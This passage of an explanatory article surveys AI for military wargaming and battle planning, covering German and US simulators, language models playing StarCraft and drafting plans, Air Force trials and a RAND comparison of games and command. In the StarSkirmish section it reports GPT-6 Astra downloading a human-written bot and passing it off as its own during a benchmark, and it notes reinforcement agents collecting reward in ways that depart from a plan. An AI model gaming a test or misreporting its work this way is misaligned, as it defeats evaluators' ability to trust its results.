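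That explanation is plausible. If a defender never moves its reserve, a flanking attack succeeds even when it is slow and badly timed, so training does not push the agent to improve it. DeepMind designed AlphaStar's league to prevent this problem. The result also casts some doubt on the US Army's agents, whose reported tests had no person playing Red.

### Orders in words

By 2022 the developers had replaced the 58,000 actions with short written orders. Each order combined up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125, for example "Company 2_110 and Company 2_115 attack left comprehensive Enemy 1". In principle this allows about 6 × 10¹⁶ (125⁸) sentences, but the network picks one word at a time, and the system blocks words that make no sense at that moment, such as the name of a destroyed company.

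The new agent needed only about 38 per cent as much practice to reach a similar result, partly because hand-written scripts carried out its orders. The old agent had to work out each company's movements, while the new one could order an attack from the left and leave the route to the scripts. Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that the two are therefore not fully comparable.

Because the orders are written, an officer can also read each one and overrule it in real time, which matters in an army whose policy leaves decisions to people.

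The next version also let the officer set the agent's aim. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, made the reward depend on a priority that the agent receives as text. The agent hurried when told to attack as quickly as possible, but the same network moved differently when told to lose as few of its own units as possible, and this second strategy was better in most cases. An officer could order the agent to move unseen at first, then to destroy the enemy once the two sides met.

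Training with three priorities was slower at first than training with one, but later produced a higher win rate. Möbius and colleagues think the changing aims made the agent try more strategies. They also attribute trained units' unrealistic behavior to the rewards used in training. For instance, a reward that counts only kills teaches units to hunt the enemy and neglect the mission. Officers can influence this trade-off by choosing among several rewards, but someone still has to design each reward well.

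### A teacher worse than its pupil

Training still took up to three weeks, and the agents tended to settle for simple solutions that needed no coordination. Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications*, went back to scripted players, this time as temporary teachers. At each step a script proposed an action for the situation the agent was in, and training increased

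J = J_PPO + β × (average log of the probability the agent gave to the script's action)

where J_PPO is the ordinary objective. The number β sets how much copying counts. It usually started at 2 and fell steadily to 0 over 40 million steps, so after 10 million it was 1.5.

There were twelve levels of difficulty, and the agent had to win 70 per cent of its battles at one level to reach the next. Scripts helped it only on the first three. The script for the third level, a simple flanking attack, won only 45 per cent of its battles. Even so, the agent learned that level in fewer than half the steps it needed without scripts, and reached the highest level in about a third of the steps.

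The agent ended up worse when the developers phased out the scripts' help (β) over 300 million steps instead of 100 million. A higher starting β sped up early learning but led to lower final win rates. DeepMind could keep pulling AlphaStar towards human play throughout training because the human players it learned from were good, whereas ReLeGSim's agent soon became better than its scripts.

### From commander to plan tester

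In the latest published version, described in *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025), the agent now tests operational plans drawn by people instead of devising its own. An officer places units on a map, draws arrows for the main and supporting attacks, and marks which unit should go round a flank. The agent then fights the battle within that plan many times under varying conditions. The program reports how often the mission succeeded, the losses and the time taken, and draws heatmaps that show where units went and where they were lost.

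The hard part was making the agent obey. The developers first added rewards for staying near the planned route and penalties for leaving it. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code, its parts pulled against each other, and the agent still collected points in ways that departed from the plan. They then removed every action that broke the plan, a technique called action masking. If the network's original probability for action *a* is p(a), and m(a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

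π(a) = m(a) p(a) / Σ m(b) p(b)

If the agent gives a 50 per cent probability to a square on its route, 30 per cent to a short cut through a village off the route, and 20 per cent to another square on the route, masking changes these to 71, 0 and 29 per cent. The agent can't take the short cut however many points it would earn, so the reward can be simple again.

The developers also dropped written orders. Their many possible combinations slowed learning, invalid ones needed elaborate fallback rules, and masking was hard to apply to sentences. The agent now picks a company, then a type of action, then a target, much as AlphaStar does. The developers had also tried two levels of command, with one agent giving orders to others, but the lower-level agents struggled to balance following orders with responding to their local situation.

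Agents still help people come up with plans. The developers first let an agent fight without one, then used heatmaps of the routes it took most often to draw up plans for testing. One run through every difficulty level, with up to seven units a side, took 12 days on a single consumer graphics card and 60 processors, far less hardware than AlphaStar's league needed.

Möbius and colleagues call their results strong evidence for the approach. The experiments show that masking enforces a plan better than rewards do, but they are much weaker evidence that the tool assesses plans correctly, because nobody compared its assessments with those of experienced staff officers. If an attack fails in the simulator, the heatmap does not show whether the plan was bad or the agent carried it out badly. The developers also admit that masking can stop an agent from leaving its route to avoid a threat, which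 a good officer would do. The opposing side in the simulated test strictly follows its own plan, so the test does not show how a plan would fare against an enemy who adapts to it. The project's papers from 2022 to 2025 report no rematch with an officer.

Two projects have grown out of this work, and one of them, KITU, applies it to drones. DefenseMirror's *Airbus, Quantum Systems Test Autonomous Swarm Technology* describes a flight in Manching, Germany, on 1 August 2024, in which seven drones searched for targets together without GPS. Airbus' *Why we need AI within Defence* says that the drones' controller trained in ReLeGSim. That makes the controller the part of this research that has come closest to the field, though finding targets with seven drones is a much narrower job than commanding a battalion.

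The other project, KITCH, connects a language model to military documents and simulations. Airbus' *KITCH* (2025), a sales brochure, reports that the German armed forces' planning office has tested it. By June 2026 the company was planning a network of language-model agents for military staffs and had defined about 90 of them, according to Airbus (2026). ReLeGSim is still offered as a tool for comparing tactical options.

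### Britain's view through the fog

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used StarCraft II in a programme called Machine Speed Command and Control. The consultancy Cambridge Consultants built assistants for a human player rather than an artificial player. *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, by Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues, describes a network that estimates the current positions of hidden enemy units, with a level of confidence, and a second tool that recognises the enemy's strategy and detects when it changes.

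Recorded games are well suited to training the first tool. A StarCraft replay stores the players' clicks, and running them through the game again reproduces the match exactly. The researchers could therefore give the network what one player saw at a given moment, have it predict the full state of the game, and compare the prediction with the actual state. They used 79,806 games between Terran players, whose tanks and infantry look most like real forces. They took a snapshot every two seconds, so a typical 15-minute game gave about 450.

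The network receives the map as a 64 by 64 grid with 87 layers of information. Forty layers count the player's own units by type. Another forty count the visible enemy units, plus any enemy buildings seen earlier, at their last known position. The rest include terrain, resources, areas in view, and "blips", which are contacts that a sensor tower has detected but not identified. A memory component combines this information over time. If a scout saw two infantry buildings a minute ago and an unidentified group has since appeared on the sensor, the network can learn that infantry is probably on its way.

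It learns this from what StarCraft players usually do, so an opponent who does something unusual can mislead it. The researchers write that their data came only from experienced and expert players, but they included anyone who gave at least 10 commands a minute and had a rating of 1,000. DeepMind set a much higher bar for the games AlphaStar copied.

In *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2*, slides from May 2024, Sanchez reports that the estimates worked and that the network found some types of unit better than others. Commanders could send scouts to look for the types it finds badly. This seems the most practical result of the project, because it helps people decide where to look even if the network is wrong about some things.

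The company also tested how best to show the estimates. Employees watched recorded games with no explanation of the AI's output, a text explanation or a graphical one, and rated each version from 1 to 5. The graphical version's reliability rating stayed above 3 throughout. The version without explanations started at a similar level but fell to 2.1 by the fourth of five segments. Viewers also trusted both explained versions more than the unexplained one. The company did not measure whether viewers made better decisions or whether they trusted the AI less when it was wrong, which matters because an explanation that makes people trust a wrong estimate would do harm. According to the slides, the next step is to move from the game to more realistic simulators.

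### Commercial wargames and Chinese agents

Some existing simulators are realistic enough to train in. Command: Modern Operations is a commercial game of modern air and naval warfare with a large number of real ships, aircraft and sensors. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Military Simulations in Command* (2024) presents an agent for the game that adapts methods from AlphaStar and OpenAI Five and is trained with PPO. Its actions take parameters, such as the unit and target for an attack order. The agent can play a wide range of the game's scenarios, though not necessarily well, so it is more general than the Tiger Claw agents, which learned one battle.

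Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, reported that a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human teams seven games to one at a wargaming contest in 2017. Eight games is a small sample, and the result does not show how the program would have done once its opponents knew how it played.

In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an artificial commander from the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. It replaces the most senior officer in large computer wargames, which real generals rarely have time to attend. Its makers wanted it to be believable more than unbeatable, so they modelled it on an experienced human commander and limited its memory so that it forgets things, as people do. The Chinese military confined it to the laboratory.

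### Marines against Strategy Robot

The US Marine Corps has now arranged a contest between an AI commander and people who know how to fight. The German developers stopped reporting such contests after 2021. In the Marines' 2024 online tournament, up to 1,000 players still fought each other, according to the Corps' *Top Tactics 24 Wargaming Tournament* (2024). When the Marines did use AI in wargames, people supplied the initial strategy. "We know we want humans giving commands," one of those involved said in National Defense's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023).

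In the Mindgame tournament, the AI commands one side in Command Professional Edition, a version of Command for professional users. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that members of the armed forces, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play against the AI online, in battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Afterwards, players can ask a language model what they did well or badly. The Marine Corps scheduled the tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 and had published no results by 5 December.

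The company Strategy Robot made the AI. Its founder, Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, led the work on Libratus, a program that beat leading poker professionals in 2017. In poker, as in war, each side hides something, and the poker programs use game theory to deal with this. The Marine Corps has not published how the new AI works beyond saying that it uses "computational game-theory techniques", but the general method is well known.

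Take an invented battle in which the attacker goes north or south and the defender can guard only one side. The numbers are the attacker's chance of success:

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack north** | 20% | 80% |
| **Attack south** | 60% | 30% |

An attacker who always goes south will succeed only 30 per cent of the time once the defender notices, but one who goes north at random one time in three will succeed 46.7 per cent of the time whichever side the defender guards. This mix is the attacker's Nash equilibrium strategy.

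Programs find such mixtures in much larger games by minimising regret. The program plays both sides. For each option, it keeps a running total of how much better that option would have done than what it played, and it then chooses options in proportion to their positive totals. Here both sides start by choosing evenly, and the attack succeeds 47.5 per cent of the time. Going north would have given 50 per cent and going south 45, so the attacker's totals are +2.5 and −2.5 and it goes north in the second round. The defender's totals lead it to guard the north, and the attack succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, when going south would have given 60. The attacker's totals are now 2.5 and 37.5, so in the third round it goes north about 6 per cent of the time. The attacker's choices keep swinging, but over many rounds its average chance of going north approaches one in three.

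League training has the same goal but protects an agent only from attacks that other agents in the league have found. Regret minimisation covers every option in the game it is given, and it provably approaches the equilibrium in a two-sided contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. Unlike AlphaStar, programs like Libratus also keep calculating during play for the current situation. Marine officials write that their AI "continuously assesses the battlespace" and adjusts its strategy, which would fit this approach.

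The proof covers only the game that the program solves. A battle between carrier groups has far too many possible positions to solve directly, so someone has to simplify it first, and a human player may find a move that the simplified version left out. An equilibrium strategy is also cautious. Against a defender who guards the north every time, it still succeeds only 46.7 per cent of the time, while going south would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

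Over four months, players may face the AI more than once and share what they learn, which AlphaStar's opponents on the public ladder could not easily do. If people win more often in March than in December, they will have found weaknesses that the calculation did not reveal.

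## Language models as StarCraft players and as battle planners

AlphaStar, the Tiger Claw agents and ReLeGSim's commander each learned one game or simulator from thousands or millions of practice battles. A language model is trained on text and can answer questions, write code and propose plans. It can attempt a new battle as soon as someone describes it in words. Researchers have had language models play StarCraft order by order, write programs that play it, and draft battle plans for other software to carry out. So far the models play badly but write decent programs. Armed forces care most about the plans, whose quality is the hardest to measure.

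### Turning the game into text

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2024) presented TextStarCraft II, which replaces the picture on the screen with a written report. The report lists the player's resources, units, buildings, research and work in progress, along with any enemy units and buildings in view. For example, it might list 500 minerals, 200 gas, 15 Zealots and two Gateways (the buildings that produce Zealots). The model responds with orders such as training five workers, sending one to scout or attacking the enemy base. Scripts then choose where each building goes and which enemy each unit shoots. The model decides what to buy and when to attack, but it doesn't have to pull damaged Stalkers out of a fight, which AlphaStar did very well.

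Asking the model for an order at every step would be slow and expensive, so Ma and colleagues collect several reports, shorten each one with fixed rules and give the model the whole batch. The model writes an overview, an analysis, a guess at the opponent's strategy and a list of decisions. A program then extracts the valid orders and puts them in a queue. If a batch holds ten reports, the model writes ten orders at once, and the game carries out the last one nine steps after the newest report. That delay hardly matters when building a supply depot but could ruin an ambush.

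GPT-3.5's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a short prompt, it won 12.5 per cent of its games against the game's level 4 built-in opponent, out of ten levels, and none against level 5. With a longer prompt that led it through the steps above, it won 84 per cent against level 4, 50 per cent against level 5 and only 8 per cent against level 6.

In Ma and colleagues' tests against level 5, GPT-4 won 12 of its 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro five, GLM-4 four and Claude 2.1 three. They write that most of the models they tested defeated level 5, which is true only if a single win counts. Two years later, the programs that Claude Fable 5 wrote for Huang and Xiao won all their test games at that level.

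Matches against people run in real time, so Ma and colleagues needed a faster model. They trained a small one, with 1.8 billion parameters, on the records of GPT-3.5's games, and it ran on a home computer. Small models trained only on the games GPT-3.5 won beat level 5 in 48 of 100 games, compared with 28 for those trained on all its games. Against people, the small model won all ten games with a newcomer, five of ten with a player in the gold league, and none with a Grandmaster or a professional. Ma and colleagues conclude that it plays at gold level. But five wins in ten games against one person are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent, so it would be safer to place the model somewhere between a newcomer and a Grandmaster.

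They also argue that their model makes more logical decisions than AlphaStar. In one game AlphaStar failed to build defences against flying raiders, while in another the language model detected the enemy's buildings, predicted an early ground attack and built defences in time. These are single moments from different games, and AlphaStar beat most of the Grandmasters it played. The language model's real advantage is that it gives written reasons for its orders. An officer can check those reasons against the map, but can't do that with a list of action probabilities.

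*Orak* (2025), a set of tests on many video games, removes the time pressure from StarCraft II by pausing the game while the model thinks. The model then gives five orders at a time. This tests whether a model can plan a match, but a model that does well with the game paused may still lose in real time.

### Ten orders a minute

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran the game in real time. He had built a version of Brood War, the 1998 expansion of StarCraft, that people could play only by instructing AI agents. Friends who had hardly ever played did surprisingly well. They said they had told the agent to attack, and it had built a small army and done the rest. He then had the agents play each other without people.

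The tournament had 171 matches, which is the number that 19 entrants need to meet each other once. Swerdlow entered some models several times with different settings for how long they think before acting. Each of these entries played 18 games:

| Model | Thinking setting | Wins | Orders a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 14 | 25.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 16 | 17.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Very high | 18 | 12.6 |
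| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 12 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 13 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Very high | 11 | 8.0 |

Claude Fable came third overall with 15 wins, giving 12.6 orders a minute, the same rate as the winner. That is one order every 4.8 seconds, or about every 114 game frames. Even a slow human player gives about 30 a minute. Longer thinking seems to have helped Astra but did not clearly help Sol, though a difference of two wins in 18 games could easily be luck.

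Slowness decided many games. Older models played as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models made this mistake less often. One of the best tactics in the tournament was to send a single worker to harass the enemy's base, because the opposing model would spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. Grok 4.6 was the extreme case, writing more than 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning in one 43-minute game while sending only six batches of orders and never producing a combat unit.

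But the models also made mistakes that playing faster would not have fixed. OpenAI's models often set up helper agents, one for the economy, one for producing soldiers and one for leading the army. The helpers could have used ordinary language to coordinate, but they told each other very little. The one leading the army didn't know that the others were planning a larger force, so it sent each new soldier straight into an attack, as beginners do, and the enemy killed the soldiers one at a time. Sukhbaatar's and Peng's agents exchanged lists of numbers instead of words, but they had learned through training what was worth passing on.

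When Swerdlow gave the models some direction, acting in effect as their military commander, they timed their attacks much better and their helpers worked together. This fits his friends' experience and suggests that these models need someone to set the goal and coordinate the parts.

He judges that no model played above beginner level. Even Astra and Fable could not defend against simple attacks, and he thinks a beginner who rushed the enemy base with defensive cannons would have won every game. This is his opinion from watching the matches, since the ranking includes no human players. An 18–0 record against other language models does not measure strength against people, but 12 orders a minute and single soldiers walking into a defended base make his verdict easy to believe.

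### Writing the player instead

A model that writes a program to play the match does its reasoning beforehand, so its speed no longer matters. LLM Skirmish, an earlier test, was designed in response to models that could write whole software projects but got stuck in a children's Pokémon game. It uses a strategy game that players control entirely through code, which the models are good at writing.

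Kai McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026) took the same approach to Brood War. The first edition gave each of ten models one hour to write a Protoss bot. Each model started with a bot that could only mine, the source code of three demonstration bots, and tools for predicting the outcome of fights and analysing maps. It could compile its code, play practice games and read what had happened in them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place.

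The second edition, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), followed on 15 October. It ran nine models at their highest thinking settings, each in its own maker's coding software and without internet access. Each model wrote five bots, and each bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, for 1,170 games per model. GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, at little more than a tenth of Astra's cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, each winning between 37 and 39 per cent of its games.

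Ten of the 13 opponents were competitive bots written by people. Astra's bots are still far behind the three strongest, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, and won only about 19 of 270 games against them, or 7 per cent. McPheeters points out that the one-hour limit is partly responsible. But he used only three two-player maps, and real bot tournaments are considerably harder.

During a separate match series in early October, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust and used it in place of its own bot. McPheeters noticed, restored the model's own code and let it continue, according to Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026).

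The results look much weaker than Huang and Xiao's, in which Astra's programs beat StarCraft II's highest cheating level. The games differ, but the difference in opponents probably explains more of the gap. Blizzard made its built-in players for customers to practise against, whereas programmers wrote Stardust and its rivals to beat other bots. A planning tool that beats a simulator's standard enemy may likewise have beaten only a weak opponent.

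The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. This may have contributed to their success, or stronger models may just tend to practise this way. With only nine models, we can't tell which, and Claude Fable 5.1 did well while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Scores were only weakly related to a widely used index of general ability that combines many tests of language models (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). A military staff that chose a planning tool by its general ranking could therefore choose badly.

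Huang and Xiao also found that in 18 of the 21 cases where a coding agent predicted how well its finished program would do, the program did worse than predicted on games it had not met before. Most agents had tested the final version too little to predict this well. On StarCraft II, the typical Claude Fable 5 session ran only two new full-length games with the program it handed in. Since these forecasts were usually too optimistic even in games where the agents could run tests, nobody should rely on a model's forecast of a battle plan, which it can't test.

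### A plan for Tiger Claw

*COA-GPT* applies a language model to Tiger Claw, the riverbed battle on which the US Army had trained its AI commander. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory used GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They put everything the models needed into the instructions and did no further training.

The instructions tell the model to act as a commander's assistant. They include the mission (cross by several bridges, destroy the enemy and take objective Lion), the names and coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. The doctrine is three short notes that list six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The notes don't include instructions for carrying out an envelopment, so any information the model had about that came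 from its original training text.

For each course of action, the model writes a name and a summary that has to explain why the plan is feasible, worth its risk, suited to the mission and different from the other plans. It then orders each unit either to go to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way or to attack one particular enemy unit. The unit follows that order until the battle ends, even if it is ambushed.

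The commander sees the plans as arrows on a map, picks a plan and asks for changes in ordinary language. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two pieces of feedback on every plan. They first told the model to send both friendly aircraft against the enemy aircraft. They then told it to send only the scout to the northern bridge and to split everything else except the aircraft into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit.

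They generated five plans for each version of the system and tested each plan in ten battles. They compared the scores with the published results of the laboratory's earlier agents, including the one that had learned from a human demonstration, and with those of a human expert who played 15 battles with mouse and keyboard. Without feedback, the version that received only text scored higher on average than all the earlier agents, and the version that also received an image of the battlefield scored about the same as them. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4 per cent below the expert. It wrote a plan in seconds, whereas the agent that learned from the demonstration had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn.

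Each version fought 50 battles, ten with each of five plans. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the ten battles with one plan are nearly the same, and Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in their results to differences between the plans. The 50 battles are therefore weaker evidence than 50 independent battles would be.

The feedback also gave the model much of the plan. Both pieces came from people who knew the scenario well, and they set the same priorities as the best of Basak and colleagues' fixed rules, Red's helicopters and artillery, except that they left the artillery to the ground units. A plan that a person wrote directly from those two instructions would have been a useful extra baseline. If it had scored as well as the model's plan, the model's contribution would have been to turn English into commands, which is useful to a busy staff but is a different skill from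 finding a good plan.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, both with and without feedback, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this is because COA-GPT gave each unit only one command, while every other method could react during the battle. That is plausible, and a commander's written plan would fail in the same way if nobody adjusted it.

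The scoring hid these losses because the 10 points for a river crossing offset a lost unit, as in the earlier Tiger Claw training. COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the earlier agents and lost more of its own, yet it scored higher, so the extra points must have come from getting more units across the river and keeping them there. With invented numbers, a plan that takes 14 units across, loses 12 and destroys 13 scores 140 − 120 + 130 = 150, while one that takes four across, loses three and destroys 13 scores 40 − 30 + 130 = 140. The first plan scores higher, but few commanders would choose to lose nine more units to get the extra units across.

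Red was an easy enemy for a plan written in advance. Its units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired when Blue came into range, while its aircraft flew a set patrol. The model also knew where they all started. Goecks and Waytowich write that their system can adapt to new terrain and forces without retraining, which is an advantage over the trained agents. But they tested it only on this scenario and left others for future work.

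### Trials with the US Air Force

The Air Force has tested planning software against its own staff in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in 2025, people and AI tools were given a set of targets, aircraft and weapons and asked for detailed plans to strike the targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked.

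The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the AI tools were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. It adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, about 90 of those would be faulty.

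Someone has to find the faulty plans. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, the people's three plans take 19 minutes, or 6.3 minutes each, and the machines' ten plans take just over ten minutes, or about one minute each. The machines' speed advantage per plan falls from 400 times to about six, and almost all the time spent on their plans goes on checking. At that rate, checking all 300 solutions to a single problem would take five hours.

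The third experiment used less routine problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one tool produced more plans and made fewer errors than the people.

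| Experiment | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second (2025): strike given targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy similar to people's |
| Third (reported January 2026): varied problems | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool |

The gap between 97 and 48 per cent is large enough to take seriously, but it compares the best machine with typical people, and the best human team may have done much better than 48 per cent. The Air Force, which is developing this kind of software, also graded the plans itself. The trials tested planning tools from several companies, so good results in DASH support automated planning in general, but would support language models only for the tools that use one. A conventional optimisation program can also calculate fuel, timings and routes, and may do so more reliably than a language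 model.

Companies sell language models for this purpose. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is an advertisement that draws on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to put AI agents into the planning staffs of the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The 36 per cent figure is the vendor's own and measures speed, so it is no evidence that the plans are better. It is far below the gains in DASH, which makes sense because drafting options is only part of a staff's work. If drafting takes a third of the time, even a tool that drafts instantly can save only a third.

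Language models have moved from trials into operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. The Air Force also expects to use more AI in exercises. According to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), a senior official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform wargames in the coming years.

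### Could a slow player be a good planner?

A model that loses to a worker wandering round its base may still be able to draft battle plans, because the two jobs make different demands. A staff preparing tomorrow's attack has hours, so waiting two minutes for the model does no harm. Other people or programs carry out the plan, so the model doesn't have to steer tanks, and a person can read the plan first and reject it. The experiments partly fit this explanation. Swerdlow's models did better when he directed them, and GPT-3.5 could win half its games against a middling opponent when scripts handled the fighting.

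Asking for many plans also helps, provided that they fail for different reasons. If each plan has a 70 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, three plans will all fail 2.7 per cent of the time, and ten will almost never all fail. But plans from one model may share a mistake. If the model wrongly assumes that a bridge can carry tanks, every plan that uses the bridge will fail, however many the model writes. A human staff can also share a wrong assumption, though its members have different experience.

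The argument against using language models as battle planners is that they play StarCraft badly partly because they plan badly. Sending soldiers out one by one, delaying research and leaving a base undefended are errors of judgement that a model makes even without time pressure. Plans also have to change during a battle. COA-GPT's heavy losses show what can happen when a force follows its first instructions to the end, but if the model has to replan mid-battle, its thinking time matters again.

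The simplest way to test which explanation matters more would be to run the Brood War tournament twice, once in real time and once with the game paused while each model thinks, and to add human beginners to both. If the models are only slow, pausing the game should let them beat the beginners. If they still send soldiers out one at a time, they have a planning problem that more time does not solve.

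The Army's blind test of CADET, a planning tool from the 1990s, is a good template for testing military plans written by language models. Testers would give officers and models the same briefing, including gaps and some wrong reports about the enemy, in scenarios that the models' developers had never seen. They would count every plan the models produced, so that a vendor could not show only the best. They would then try the plans against a human opponent who was free to do something unexpected.

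A further experiment would test the officers who check the plans, because the argument for a fallible planner depends on them catching its mistakes. Researchers could mix plans with known faults, such as a route over a bridge that can't carry tanks or a strike that leaves an aircraft without the fuel to return, with sound ones and count how many faulty plans the officers approve under time pressure. If 30 of 100 plans were faulty, officers who missed one faulty plan in five would approve six bad plans. If 97 per cent of the plans were valid, as with the Air Force's best tool, the same officers would approve fewer than one bad plan in every 100. That assumes they would check as carefully when nearly every plan is sound, but people tend to stop looking for faults when they rarely find any.

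## What carries over from the game to a battlefield

When DeepMind published AlphaStar's Grandmaster results in October 2019, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, predicted that armies would take the program as a model for battle planning. He thought this would be a mistake because data from wars such as those in Syria and Yemen was too sparse to learn from, and because the moves of a program like AlphaStar were unpredictable.

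David Silver of DeepMind saw much less reason to worry. According to the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, he said AlphaStar had a military use only in the sense that a chess program might lead to one. He also told Kahn that the game's science-fiction setting made it too unlike real fighting to have any immediate, direct military application.

Sharkey was soon proved right about the armies. The US Army's work on Tiger Claw began that same month, and Narayanan and colleagues cited the success of AI in StarCraft II as one reason for it. *從下棋到作戰* ("From playing chess to fighting wars"), a paper from a Taiwanese defence institute, credits AlphaStar with encouraging the United States and China to invest in wargame AI that may later support battlefield decisions. Silver's comparison with chess was less reassuring than he may have intended, because a board game had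 already interested China. After AlphaGo beat a top South Korean player in 2016, the BBC reports, the Chinese military published a document on "the enormous potential of artificial intelligence in combat command".

AlphaStar's network can only produce StarCraft orders, so it could not command a brigade. But Vinyals and colleagues describe its learning methods as "in principle applicable to other complex domains", and the developers of ReLeGSim, a German battle simulator, reused much of AlphaStar's design.

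Whether such methods work in a war depends on the transfer gap, which is the performance a system loses when it leaves the simulation it trained in and meets conditions that the simulation left out:

gap = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

Here J is the average return of policy π. No published project has measured J_real for an AI that commands a whole force, so the evidence about the gap is indirect.

### RAND's comparison of games and command

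The US Air Force asked RAND, an American research organisation, where AI could help its commanders. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) compared ten games and test environments with ten command processes. The games included chess, Go, poker, bridge and StarCraft II. The processes ranged from planning a day's air strikes to retargeting nuclear weapons.

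Each game and each command process received a score from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent) on each of ten features that make a problem hard. Every score had a written definition. For speed, 0 meant that a response could take weeks, 2 meant hours, and 4 meant seconds. Two researchers rated each game, and their scores never differed by more than one point. For each command process, one officer with at least two years' experience of the job gave the ratings in an interview.

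| Feature (a higher score is harder) | StarCraft II | Average of ten games | Average of ten command processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of response needed | 4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Changing conditions | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Number of states and actions | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Difficulty of splitting the problem into parts | 3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Scarcity of data | 0 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Noise and clutter | 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
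| Chance in the results of actions | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Missing information | 2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Risks and benefits at stake | 0 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The ratings also allow a rough test of Silver's remark about chess. The distance between any two activities is the sum of the differences between their ten ratings. StarCraft is 4 points from chess. The nearest command process to StarCraft is operational assessment, in which a staff works out how well the day's air operations went, at 10 points. Reassigning reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors is 11 points away. The Army's main planning process, which is closest to what the Tiger Claw agents and COA-GPT attempt, is 17 points away, and nuclear retargeting is 19. On average, the command processes are 14.4 points from StarCraft, 16.4 from chess and 13.8 from bridge. On these ratings, StarCraft is only slightly more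 like military command than chess is, and bridge is more like it than either.

This calculation crudely gives all ten features equal weight, and the ratings are coarse. StarCraft scores the same as chess for complexity and lower than Go, though it has vastly more possible states than either. Walsh and colleagues note that because only one officer rated each process, they could not check whether another would have agreed. People may also rate their own job as harder than an outsider would. But this bias cannot explain most of the gap in data, changing conditions and stakes, since the rules of chess are fixed and no lives depend on the result.

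StarCraft requires faster responses than nearly all command processes, which makes it harder in that respect. Staff work usually takes hours or days, so a machine's quick reactions help much less there than in the game.

The RAND team also asked a panel of AI researchers which abilities a system needs to cope with each feature. The panel rated robustness, meaning sensible behaviour in unforeseen circumstances, as extremely important for nine of the ten features. For seven, it gave the same rating to assurance, meaning that an expert can confirm the system works as intended. The team then scored ten AI methods. The four that learn averaged 0.8 out of 4 for robustness and 0 for assurance, while the six that do not learn averaged 2 and 3.3.

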